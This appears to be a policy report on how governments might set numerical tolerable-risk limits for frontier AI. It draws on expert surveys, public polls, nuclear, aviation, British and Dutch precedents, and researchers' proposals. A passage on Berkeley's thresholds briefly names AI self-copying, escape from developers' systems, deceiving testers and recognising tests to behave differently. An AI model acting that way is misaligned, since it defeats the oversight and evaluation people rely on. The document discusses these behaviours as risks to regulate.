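| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Respondents strongly rejected "companies for now", which suggests that most did not want companies to keep sole control while governments gain experience. They were neutral about a shared arrangement in which, for example, governments set outer bounds and companies set individual thresholds within them.

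Respondents' support for panels is compatible with the state setting the limit with a panel advising it. A panel has no legal power unless a government grants it, and respondents strongly agreed that government authorities should be able to enforce thresholds (1.46). They wanted input from academics (1.43) and civil society (1.28) more than from the general public (0.66), and some warned that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

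The researchers acknowledge that asking about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable. They also held an open consultation with 45 participants, which did not directly ask who should decide. Twelve participants stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation.

### What the public wants

Polls find little support for leaving the decision to companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. It also found that 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The question did not specify who would write the standards.

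Americans also want the government to act on AI, but many are unhappy with how it is handling the issue. In an autumn 2026 AP-NORC poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

People do not always choose the government first when pollsters offer other options. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, asked who should determine whether and how companies develop advanced AI. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and technology companies came fourth. Among the 15% who knew least about AI's current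 abilities, technology companies came first.

In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, voters across parties agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). That finding deserves less weight because few people would side with the billionaires, and because the poll was for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who signed the letter to the Senate. AI also ranked last among 13 issues that the voters cared about.

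Few polls ask how much risk people would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes one that did, a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. Noetel was one of the survey's researchers and advocates regulation. Nearly all respondents (94%) expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

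Such answers are hard to turn into a legal limit. People often accept more risk in daily life, for example by driving, than they say they would in a survey, and the experts in the 2024 survey were neutral (−0.02) on whether everyday behaviour should guide risk thresholds. The aviation comparison is also ambiguous, because an airline passenger's risk is a chance of death per flight, and a model that millions of people use at once has no obvious equivalent of a flight. A government that wanted to match aviation would first have to decide whether to compare the risk to each person, total deaths a year, or the chance of a single large disaster.

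## How do governments set tolerable risk in other dangerous industries?

Regulators in older industries have had to choose both a number and a unit for their risk limits. They count risk per person, per reactor, per flight-hour or per site. Expert committees and regulators chose most of the figures, often after a disaster. Officials tend to use them to guide decisions about plants and designs rather than as legal limits.

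### How the US nuclear regulator arrived at 0.1%

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define the term. For the next two decades, engineers had no method for estimating how likely a reactor accident was. Regulators relied on cautious designs with several layers of protection and never stated how much risk remained. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an official history from 2025, the first method came from a government study in 1975.

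Shortly after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the expert committee that advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended numerical safety goals. The Commission adopted them in August 1986, after two workshops, a public draft and a two-year trial. In the meantime, several groups proposed their own numbers, together using the three main ways of deriving a risk tolerance.

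A regulator can start from risks that people already take. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, proposed capping each person's risk of death at one in 10,000 a year, roughly the level people accept in everyday life. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, proposed one in 100,000 for the most exposed neighbour, so that a plant would not add significantly to anyone's yearly risk of dying. Both started from everyday risk, but their limits differ tenfold because they disagreed about how much an industry may add to it.

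A regulator can also set a limit for one industry by comparing it with another. The NRC's advisory committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large plant generates in a year. It proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, and a goal of fewer than two. The comparison makes sense because coal and nuclear plants do the same job, so refusing one means using more of the other. However, this method allows a laxer limit when the competing industry pollutes more.

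The remaining method weighs cost against benefit. The committee suggested that plants should keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost more than $1 million per delayed cancer death prevented, or $5 million per early death prevented. The Atomic Industrial Forum's figure was equivalent to about $1 million per life saved. Because this method permits a very high risk if reducing it is expensive enough, the committee combined it with upper limits.

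None of these methods removes the need for a value judgement. General Atomic, a reactor company, offered the regulator two possible limits for an accident with a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year. A "balanced" policy would allow the accident to cause 100 eventual cancer deaths, and a stricter policy would allow 0.1.

The Commission's goals compare nuclear risk with everyday risk. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for an average person living within a mile of a plant. A plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer for people within 10 miles. An industry guide that the Commission has endorsed translates these goals into yearly chances of about one in 2 million for an early death and one in 500,000 for a cancer death.

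Many companies had argued for 1%. The Commission chose 0.1% because people living or working near a plant would then have "no special concern" about it. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, so the figure includes a generous margin.

### From a neighbour's risk to an engineering target

An engineer who is choosing a pump cannot easily work out what it does to a neighbour's cancer risk. The NRC therefore needed targets for the plant itself. They fit together as follows:

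1. The chance of severe damage to the reactor core should be below one in 10,000 a year.
2. If the core is damaged, the chance that the containment building fails should be no more than about one in ten. The chance of a large early release of radioactive material is then about one in 100,000 a year.
3. If an average neighbour has at most a 5% chance of dying in such a release, the neighbour's yearly risk is at most one in 2 million, which meets the goal for early deaths.

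The NRC took more than a decade to settle on these targets. In 1986 the Commission also suggested a limit of one in a million a year for a "large release", without defining the term. Its staff spent years trying to define it, but gave up after concluding in 1993 that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to serve. In 1997 they proposed the figure of one in 100,000 for a large early release, which they had worked out backwards from existing risk studies.

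None of these numbers is a condition of a reactor's licence. The NRC says its 1986 policy "was not a regulation", although CFG's comparison of industries describes one in 10,000 as a level that American operators must demonstrate. In 1990 the Commission decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Staff use the targets mainly to judge proposed changes. For instance, if a plant's risk of core damage is above one in 10,000 a year, they expect its operator to propose only changes that reduce the risk or leave it the same. When they consider ordering an upgrade, they treat a reduction of at least one in 10,000 a year as clearly substantial, and then ask whether it justifies the cost.

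The policy has proved hard to revise, and the Commission has not changed it since 1986. The health goals do not cover contaminated land, which can be a major cost of a nuclear accident. Staff raised this gap in 1997 and 2000, and the Commission considered it again after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan.

### One in a billion flight-hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires any system failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable", which it interprets in its guidance as less than about one chance in a billion per flight-hour. The limits are looser for less severe failures. *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a compilation of such limits on LessWrong, lists a range from one in 10 million to one in a billion for "hazardous" failures, and one in 100,000 to one in 10 million for "major" ones.

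Aviation regulators derived their limit on catastrophic system failures from the industry's accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited the combined chance of a serious accident from system faults to one in 10 million per flight-hour. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could each destroy it, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. They acknowledged that the number 100 was arbitrary.

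The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore a limit for one type of failure. It excludes pilot error and bad weather, and a passenger's total risk is much higher. A government that wanted AI to be "as safe as flying" could not simply copy the figure, because it would first need a list of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

Manufacturers can't test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so they calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. This calculation understates the risk if a single fault can disable both. The FAA delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' own employees, which makes the checking less independent.

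### Britain's three zones

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most workplace hazards, divides risks into three zones. It regards a yearly chance of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances, and a chance below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a company must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Ziosi and colleagues note that Britain's nuclear regulator uses the same two figures.

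HSE published this scheme for nuclear power in 1988, after a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell recommended that it explain what risks it considered tolerable. It extended the scheme to other industries in 2001. HSE based the upper limit on risks that people already took, setting it at one in 1,000 a year for workers, which is close to the risk in the most dangerous occupations. It made the public's limit ten times stricter because the public does not choose the risk or earn a wage from it.

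The ALARP duty makes the middle zone demanding because a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Developer A, in the earlier example, could buy safeguards for $2 million a year that would prevent about $6 million of harm, so a British regulator could easily require them. If the regulator set the threshold for gross disproportion at three times the benefit, A would have to buy the same safeguards even at $18 million.

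The duty also gives the regulator more discretion than a number would. According to CFG, Britain's nuclear regulator has to judge each facility individually, and risk reduction can look different from one to the next. American rules may move toward relying on limits alone. In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing the similar phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from its radiation rules while keeping the exposure limits (Nuclear News, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, 2026). If a limit is the only rule, a company already below it has much less reason to reduce risk further.

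Limits on each person's risk do not distinguish between 50 people dying separately and 50 dying together. HSE therefore has a separate limit for large accidents. At a single major industrial site, the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people should not exceed one in 5,000 a year. HSE took the figure from Canvey Island, an area of oil and gas installations on the Thames, where the government had studied the danger to residents and let the sites keep operating after improvements. The limit is again based on a risk that people already faced, although officials had accepted it on the residents' behalf.

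The British limit, a 0.02% yearly chance of an event that kills 50 or more people, is the closest precedent to the severity definitions in American AI laws, which also start at 50 deaths. Developer A's 1% yearly chance of killing 60 people is 50 times that limit, and Developer B's 0.001% chance is a twentieth of it.

### A number in Dutch law

The Netherlands is unusual in having written its risk limits into legislation. After a storm flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the government appointed a committee to decide how high the dikes should be. The mathematician David van Dantzig treated this as a cost-benefit problem, in which the best height is the one that minimizes the total of building costs and expected flood damage. His calculation for the most populous region put the best flood risk at about one in 125,000 a year. The committee recommended that dikes there should withstand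 a water level with a one in 10,000 chance of being reached in any year.

Since 2017, Dutch law has aimed to limit the yearly risk of dying in a flood to one in 100,000 by 2050 for everyone who lives behind the main flood defences. Officials calculated a standard for each stretch of dike from this limit, the number of people who could die in one flood, and a new cost-benefit analysis. The legislation lists these standards, most of which are between one in 300 and one in 100,000 a year.

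Legislators could be this specific because they were mostly giving instructions to public bodies. Dutch water authorities own and maintain the dikes, and the public both pays for the work and bears the risk. A legislature that set a numerical risk limit for AI companies would have to impose it on firms that have strong commercial reasons to resist and know more about the risk than the government does.

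### When the company proposes and the regulator accepts

A regulator can also leave much of the decision to the company while keeping the right to refuse. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A public inquiry led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen recommended that operators make their own case for safety, and regulations required them to do so from 1992.

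The operator writes a safety case, in which it identifies what could cause a major accident, estimates the risks, and argues that its precautions reduce them as far as reasonably practicable. The operator may not run the installation until the regulator accepts the safety case, and must review it at least every five years. The operator remains responsible for safety after acceptance.

Operators cannot choose the level of risk entirely for themselves. Under HSE's guidance, a platform's refuge, where the crew shelters before evacuation, should fail in an accident no more than about once in 1,000 years. An operator must therefore justify its overall approach and also meet a fixed limit for the feature that would matter most in a fire. AI developers file a similar document, the Model Report, under the EU's Code, but it does not need anyone's acceptance.

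The NRC has recently moved towards this approach. Part 53, a new optional licensing route for reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Applicants must analyse their plant's overall risk and meet objectives that are "acceptable to" the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety" (eCFR, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*). The regulation contains no figure for this overall risk.

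One public commenter wanted the agency to set a number for acceptable risk, and another wanted the rule to include the 1986 health goals because they put health above efficiency. NRC (2026) rejected both requests, replying that the 1986 goals are one acceptable approach and that applicants may propose others. It added that no single requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough. The agency wanted flexibility because reactor designs now vary widely. AI regulators would have the same reason to avoid a fixed number, but like the NRC, they would then have to judge every proposal.

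In a separate proposal, the NRC describes draft guidance that would add "determinate and data-backed thresholds" for sorting possible reactor accidents into categories. These thresholds determine how a designer must analyse an accident, not how much total risk the public should bear.

### How much rarer must a larger accident be?

Limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Much of this 100,000-fold spread comes from different choices about how quickly the limit should tighten as the number of deaths rises.

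Many limits of this type have the form F = C ÷ Nᵃ, where F is the highest acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills at least N people, C sets the overall strictness, and the exponent a sets how fast the limit tightens as N grows. If a is 1, the acceptable chance falls to a tenth when N is ten times as large. If a is 2, it falls to a hundredth, which reflects a special aversion to large disasters.

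| Line for hazardous sites | Formula | At least 10 deaths | At least 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, upper limit | 0.001 ÷ N | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Netherlands, guideline | 0.001 ÷ N² | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Netherlands, former "negligible" level | 0.00001 ÷ N² | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 billion |

Hong Kong's and the Netherlands' limits differ only tenfold for accidents with 10 deaths, but a thousandfold for accidents with 1,000. The last line marked a risk too small to worry about, whereas the other two mark the edge of what is tolerable. Quoting the full range as a disagreement about tolerable risk therefore exaggerates the disagreement.

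In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed a milder penalty for large accidents. It would raise the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so 1,000 deaths would count as about 4,000. The Commission left this out of its final goals, which limit the risk to each person living near a plant. As the committee pointed out about the cancer goal in 1985, such a limit does not depend on how many people live there.

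### What these industries had that AI lacks

AI has no accident record like aviation's. Nuclear regulators also had few severe accidents to learn from, but engineers could estimate the failure rates of valves, pumps and generators and combine them. Frontier AI has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and a new model may behave differently from the last one.

In 1979 the NRC's advisory committee asked for numerical goals even though data were sparse. It accepted that engineering judgement would often be the only basis for a decision, but argued that the goals would still be useful yardsticks for that judgement. This is probably the best precedent for setting an AI risk tolerance before anyone can measure the risk well. But nuclear regulators had years afterwards to improve their methods on reactor designs that changed far more slowly than AI models do.

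The NRC's treatment of deliberate attacks is a less encouraging precedent for frontier AI, where much of the concern is about deliberate misuse. The NRC's 1983 goals excluded sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because the Commission saw no basis for measuring those risks, and it handles them through security requirements instead. Aircraft designers multiply the failure rates of two safeguards to estimate the chance that both fail. Doing the same for AI misuse could badly understate the risk, because attackers choose their targets and adapt to safeguards, and one trick might defeat both.

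Risk limits in other industries also apply to products with a defined use. Ziosi and colleagues note that safety-critical industries assess harm within a specific intended context, which a general-purpose model does not have. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a chemical spill leads directly to injuries, while AI risks may be tied more closely to capabilities or fields of knowledge.

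Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the people living near a nuclear plant, because an attack that a model makes possible could happen anywhere. If the victims of Developer A's 0.6 expected deaths a year were Americans chosen at random, each American's yearly risk would be about one in 570 million, nearly 300 times lower than the NRC's goal for early deaths. Developer A would therefore easily meet the NRC's goal while exceeding the British limit for large accidents by a factor of 50.

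## What risk levels have researchers proposed for frontier AI?

Researchers have proposed several ways to choose a risk tolerance for frontier AI, but very few numbers. The first full treatment of the subject, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), sets out the decisions a regulator or company would have to make to reach a level, but does not name one.

### What should the limit cover?

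Under this framework, the decision-maker starts by choosing which harms count. A tolerance might cover every death a model causes, or only deaths from biological attacks. A narrower scope calls for a stricter number, because each kind of harm is only part of the total. American rules for rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 the regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total almost unchanged. Similarly, if a developer had a total allowance of one in 5,000 a year for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, an equal split would leave about one in 15,000 for each.

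The limit must also specify a period and a territory. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' planning, but building a biological weapon can take several years, so a limit on harm within a year could miss that risk. They think the territory may have to be the whole world, because developers sell everywhere.

A further choice is how closely the model must be connected to the harm. The minimum test is whether the harm would have happened without the model. A regulator could also exclude indirect effects, so that the limit covers an attack by a malicious user but not the hardship of workers who lose their jobs to AI.

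For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit marginal risk, measured as an absolute increase, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. They also warn against counting competitors' expected models as part of the baseline, since each company could then justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless.

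### How strict should it be?

Koessler and colleagues break the choice of a risk level into three trade-offs: harm against benefit, the cost of safeguards, and the treatment of uncertainty. Most regulators they reviewed seem to have avoided these questions by copying limits from elsewhere, which may be why many cap a person's yearly risk of death at one in a million. Copying may not work for AI because its benefits could be unlike those of any other industry, so a government may need to do a systematic cost-benefit analysis.

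Maritime regulators have one of the few worked-out methods for setting an acceptable level of risk. They estimated how much benefit society gets from aviation for each death it causes, using airline revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefit, because a company may earn little from a scientific discovery that its model makes possible.

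If safeguards are expensive, a regulator can loosen the limit, or it can keep a fixed upper limit and require companies below it to take every reasonable precaution, as Britain does. Risk estimates are uncertain, and a mistaken estimate can block a useful model or let a dangerous one through. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are more severe and harder to reverse.

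A government that weighs benefits when setting risk limits can make almost any level of risk look worthwhile if it counts "staying ahead of China" as a benefit. Koessler and colleagues say that regulators must decide which benefits count, but they don't rule this one out. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI's promoters have replaced established ways of setting risk limits with the logic of an arms race, which justifies sacrificing safety for faster adoption. It contrasts this with the work of Chauncey Starr, who proposed a limit for nuclear plants and thought risk analysis had to take account of public attitudes and values.

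### A tolerance that informs decisions

Koessler and colleagues would use a risk tolerance mainly to set capability thresholds, by finding the capability level at which a model's estimated risk would exceed the tolerance. They want the tolerance to inform these decisions, not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. A company could keep a threshold that it estimated to allow too much risk if it had good reason to distrust the estimate, or if the capability was very beneficial. Exceeding the tolerance might instead require the company to notify its regulator, which could have a veto, or to run more tests with outside evaluators.

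This is a sensible way to treat a doubtful estimate, but it weakens the limit. Developer A, from the earlier example, could accept its 1% yearly chance of 60 deaths by arguing that its estimate was probably too high. The limit would constrain A only if someone else could reject that argument.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the risk tolerance, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. In the meantime, they ask companies to experiment with tolerances, and regulators to start comparing limits in other industries or doing cost-benefit analyses. A regulator could then set the tolerance and let companies choose their safeguards, which would reward a company for finding cheaper ones. But the regulator would have to check each company's risk estimates and might need to produce its own.

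### Berkeley's limits on what a model can do

Researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity proposed actual limits in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, mostly in words. They cover eight kinds of risk, including some that company frameworks usually leave out, such as discrimination and mass unemployment. A model would pose an intolerable risk if, for example, it:

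- was substantially more useful than the internet, scientific papers and manuals to someone planning an attack with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon
- could copy itself or escape from its developer's systems
- could substantially and persistently deceive the people testing it
- could displace so many workers, without measures such as a basic income, that large groups had no means to live.

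None of these limits includes a likelihood. The researchers wanted later users to add one and offered templates with the percentages left blank. They had reason to be cautious, because estimates of rare disasters vary widely and are hard to defend. One study they cite estimated that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and critics strongly disputed its assumptions.

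They did suggest figures for weapons and deception. A model would be intolerable if it raised an attacker's chance of success, or the accuracy or completeness of attack plans, by at least 25 percentage points. It would also be intolerable if it took a novice halfway to an expert's performance and the gain was at least 10 points. The 25-point figure roughly matches a warning level that Anthropic used at the time. The researchers chose it because a novice would reach it well before performing like an expert.

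For deception, researchers proposed a limit of 60% on a model's accuracy in telling whether it is in a test or in real use. A model that guessed would be right half the time, so 60% suggests some ability to recognise tests and behave differently in them. They are less confident in this figure because a deceptive model could hide that ability by answering at random.

The 25-point weapons figure is not a risk tolerance, because it applies only once someone attempts an attack. Suppose a model raises the chance of success by 24 points, and a successful attack would kill at least 50 people. If ten groups tried each year, the model would cause an average of 2.4 additional successful attacks a year. To stay within Britain's limit of one in 5,000 a year for such an event, attempts would have to occur less than once every 1,200 years. A government could use the 25-point figure to trigger safeguards,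 but would still need a separate limit on yearly risk.

The Berkeley researchers propose that governments decide how severe a harm society can accept and that developers be required to prove their models stay within that level. No benefit could justify an intolerable risk, but regulators would advise on how to weigh lesser risks against benefits. The paper also cites a survey in which 51% to 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

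### SaferAI's risk budget

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, comes closer to a true tolerance. It calls for a limit on probability and severity per year, such as "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage". If severity is hard to measure, the limit could combine a probability with a description of the event, such as no more than a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

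The 10% figure is an illustration, and the paper gives no derivation for it. It would also be a very lax limit, since a 10% yearly chance adds up to about 65% over ten years. Another example, which the paper calls fictional, allows a 1% yearly chance of more than $500 million in damage.

The second example does show how a tolerance would work. If a model scored 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the developer would have to protect it against theft to a specified standard, which would keep the yearly risk below 1%. Choosing any two of the tolerance, the model's abilities and the strength of the safeguards determines the third. Developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice they would often have to limit a model's abilities. If they could not achieve the required safeguards, they would have to pause development.

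Campos and colleagues compare the risk tolerance to a budget that a developer allocates to different abilities. A company that wanted a better programming model might allocate more to the risk of cyberattacks, leaving less for biological risks. The total stays fixed, and the company, which knows its products, decides how to divide it.

They argue that regulators should set the total through a democratically legitimate process, as aviation regulators do. Until then, developers should set and document their own tolerances, consult the public, and justify any significant departure from the norms in other industries. Developer A, for example, would have had to explain why its risk was 50 times the British limit.

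Few developers have followed the advice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on how well they define a risk tolerance. Almost all scored below 10%, and Meta scored highest at 22%. No company defined a tolerance that combined severity with probability. xAI received some credit for a numerical threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but this defines only severity.

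Work published in 2026 has mostly dealt with measurement. Anterola and colleagues, for example, estimated expected harm but did not say how much would be acceptable.

### One limit, five developers

A government could apply Britain's limit for a major industrial site to each frontier AI developer. That limit is a one-in-5,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people. If five developers each ran that much risk, the chance of at least one such accident would be about one in 1,000 a year, or 1% over ten years.

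The result changes if the limit applies to each model or to the whole industry. The table assumes that each developer offers four models and that the five developers share an industry limit equally.

| What the one-in-5,000 limit applies to | Allowance for one developer, per year | All five developers, per year | All five developers, over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 250 | 3.9% |
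| Each developer | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% |
| The whole industry | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.2% |

A limit on each model is the easiest to apply to release decisions, but a developer could increase its total allowance by releasing more models, or even by splitting one product into several. A limit on each developer avoids this problem, but the total allowed across all developers would still rise whenever a new company entered the market.

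Only an industry-wide limit caps the total risk to the public. This matters more for AI than for chemical plants, because each plant mainly endangers its neighbours, while every AI developer endangers much the same public. However, someone would have to divide the limit among companies. If a sixth company arrived, the other five would have to cut their shares from one in 25,000 to one in 30,000, or the newcomer would get nothing. Equal shares would also give a company with a thousand customers the same allowance as one with a billion. A regulator could allocate shares by usage or auction them, but either method could favour the largest companies.

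Developer B's yearly risk of one in 100,000 would be within all three limits, while Developer A's 1% would exceed them all and be 50 times the allowance for the entire industry.

The table also assumes that the developers' risks are independent. But attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so if four developers tightened theirs, some attackers would move to the fifth developer's model. Its risk would then rise even though the model had not changed. An attack that used two companies' models could also be counted twice, which would make the total look too high. A regulator setting an industry limit would therefore need to model the whole market rather than add up the companies' own estimates.

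A workable combination would be for the regulator to set a total risk budget for the industry, divide it among companies, and let each company decide how to spread its share across its models. This would extend SaferAI's budget idea from one company to the industry. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, which fits an industry total better than separate allowances for each company.

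### Russell's limit on extinction

The best-known figure is for human extinction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman over OpenAI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that Russell said the extinction risk humanity would accept as reasonable was "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He argued that the risk from AI should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers.

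In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell also derives a limit from nuclear power. He reasons that if a one in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year is acceptable, the limit for extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, gives Russell's meltdown figure as one in a million.

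The nuclear argument is weak because neither figure matches what regulators use. The American target for severe core damage is one in 10,000 a year, and CFG puts the French limit for reactor failure at about one in 100,000. If Russell had started from the American target and made the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter, as he did with his own figure, his limit would have been one in 100,000 to one in a million. The factor of 10 to 100 also has no stated basis and is tiny compared with the difference in deaths between a meltdown and extinction. The asteroid comparison does not depend on these figures, so it is the better argument for his number.

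Russell concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". He compares his limit with AI executives' estimates of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, but those estimates do not specify a yearly rate. His ratio works if a 10% chance is spread over about a century, or roughly 0.1% a year. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. That is more than 1% a year, at least a million times Russell's limit. Such estimates are personal judgements, and Franzen disagrees with the alarm they have caused, but the risk would still exceed Russell's limit if Hubinger's estimate were 100,000 times too high.

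Russell asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports. Before releasing a system, a developer would have to demonstrate that the risk of losing control of it was below the acceptable level.

### Why extinction may need a different rule

One way to set a limit for the risk of human extinction is to extend the limit for an accident that kills 50 people. Under the mildest common rule, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely. Applying this rule to the British limit for 50 deaths gives a maximum chance of one in 800 billion a year for an event that kills 8 billion people. The stricter Dutch guideline, which divides the allowed chance by 100 each time deaths rise tenfold, gives about one in 60 billion trillion a year.

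Russell's limit of one in 100 million permits an average of 80 deaths a year, compared with 0.01 for the British limit on a 50-death accident. That makes it about 8,000 times looser than the milder rule would allow. No developer could demonstrate a risk as low as that rule requires, and if Russell's comparison is right, humanity already faces a far larger risk from asteroids.

A stricter limit would follow the US nuclear regulator's goal that a plant add no more than 0.1% to the risks its neighbours already face. If the existing extinction risk is one in 100 million a year, AI could then add only one in 100 billion a year, whereas Russell's limit would let AI double the existing risk.

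Expected deaths also leave out important differences. After an accident that kills 50 people, survivors can investigate, compensate the families and tighten the limit, as governments did after Three Mile Island and Piper Alpha. Nobody could do this after an extinction. A one-in-5,000 yearly chance of extinction would also add up to about 18% over 1,000 years.

Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. This counts only people alive today. A government that also gave weight to future generations, who would never be born if humanity went extinct, would want a much lower limit on the risk.

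*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that measuring the loss if AI eliminated humanity requires explicit choices about values. It also argues that a probability of extinction can mislead unless its period, assumptions and exact outcome are clear. The paper separates extinction from a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future. A limit on extinction risk alone would not cover an AI system that took control of the world and left people alive.

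The British limit applies to one site, but Russell's figure is the risk the whole human race would accept, so it has to cover every developer in every country. Five developers with equal shares would each be allowed a risk of one in 500 million a year. A country that limited only its own companies would not know whether the total risk was acceptable.

A government could avoid setting a numerical risk level by prohibiting certain systems until developers have strong evidence that they can control them. *Affirmative safety* (2024), like Russell, puts the burden of proof on AI developers. Russell's rule would require them to show that extinction risk is below one in 100 million. No developer can show this, so the rule would in effect ban any system that could plausibly escape control. Russell also signed an October 2025 letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, or AI far more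 capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that avoiding extinction requires a halt covering all relevant companies and governments.

With a ban, officials would not have to defend a precise risk figure that nobody can measure, but they would still have to decide which systems it covers and what evidence would justify lifting it. Berkeley's limits on self-copying and deception could help them decide which systems to cover. The ban would also delay AI's benefits, including medical advances that could save lives. A government can weigh those benefits against the risk of an accident that kills 50 people and set a numerical limit. That trade-off is much harder to justify for extinction, because the people meant to benefit would die too.

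## Could anyone check that a developer stays within a numerical limit?

A limit of one chance in 1,000 a year constrains a developer only if someone can estimate the risk. Researchers can now do so for some kinds of misuse, but the top of an estimated range is often 30 to 100 times the bottom. A regulator could use such estimates to catch a developer far above the limit. In closer cases, whether the developer appeared to exceed the limit would depend on the method used to estimate the risk.

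### Multiplying the steps

The usual way to estimate such a risk comes from industries such as nuclear power. An analyst picks a scenario, lists the steps that must all succeed, estimates a probability for each and multiplies them. Suppose 20 groups a year try to cause a lasting blackout. Each has a 20% chance of breaking into a utility's network, then a 10% chance of reaching the control systems, then a 5% chance of doing lasting damage. One attempt therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in a year is about 2%. If an AI model doubled all three probabilities, the yearly chance would rise to about 15%. Modest errors in the estimates for each step multiply in the same way.

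*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a procedure for AI. The analyst estimates the risk without AI, then asks experts how each factor in that estimate would change if attackers had a model with a given test score. The result is a statement such as "X% probability of more than $Y in yearly damage", which a regulator can compare with a limit.

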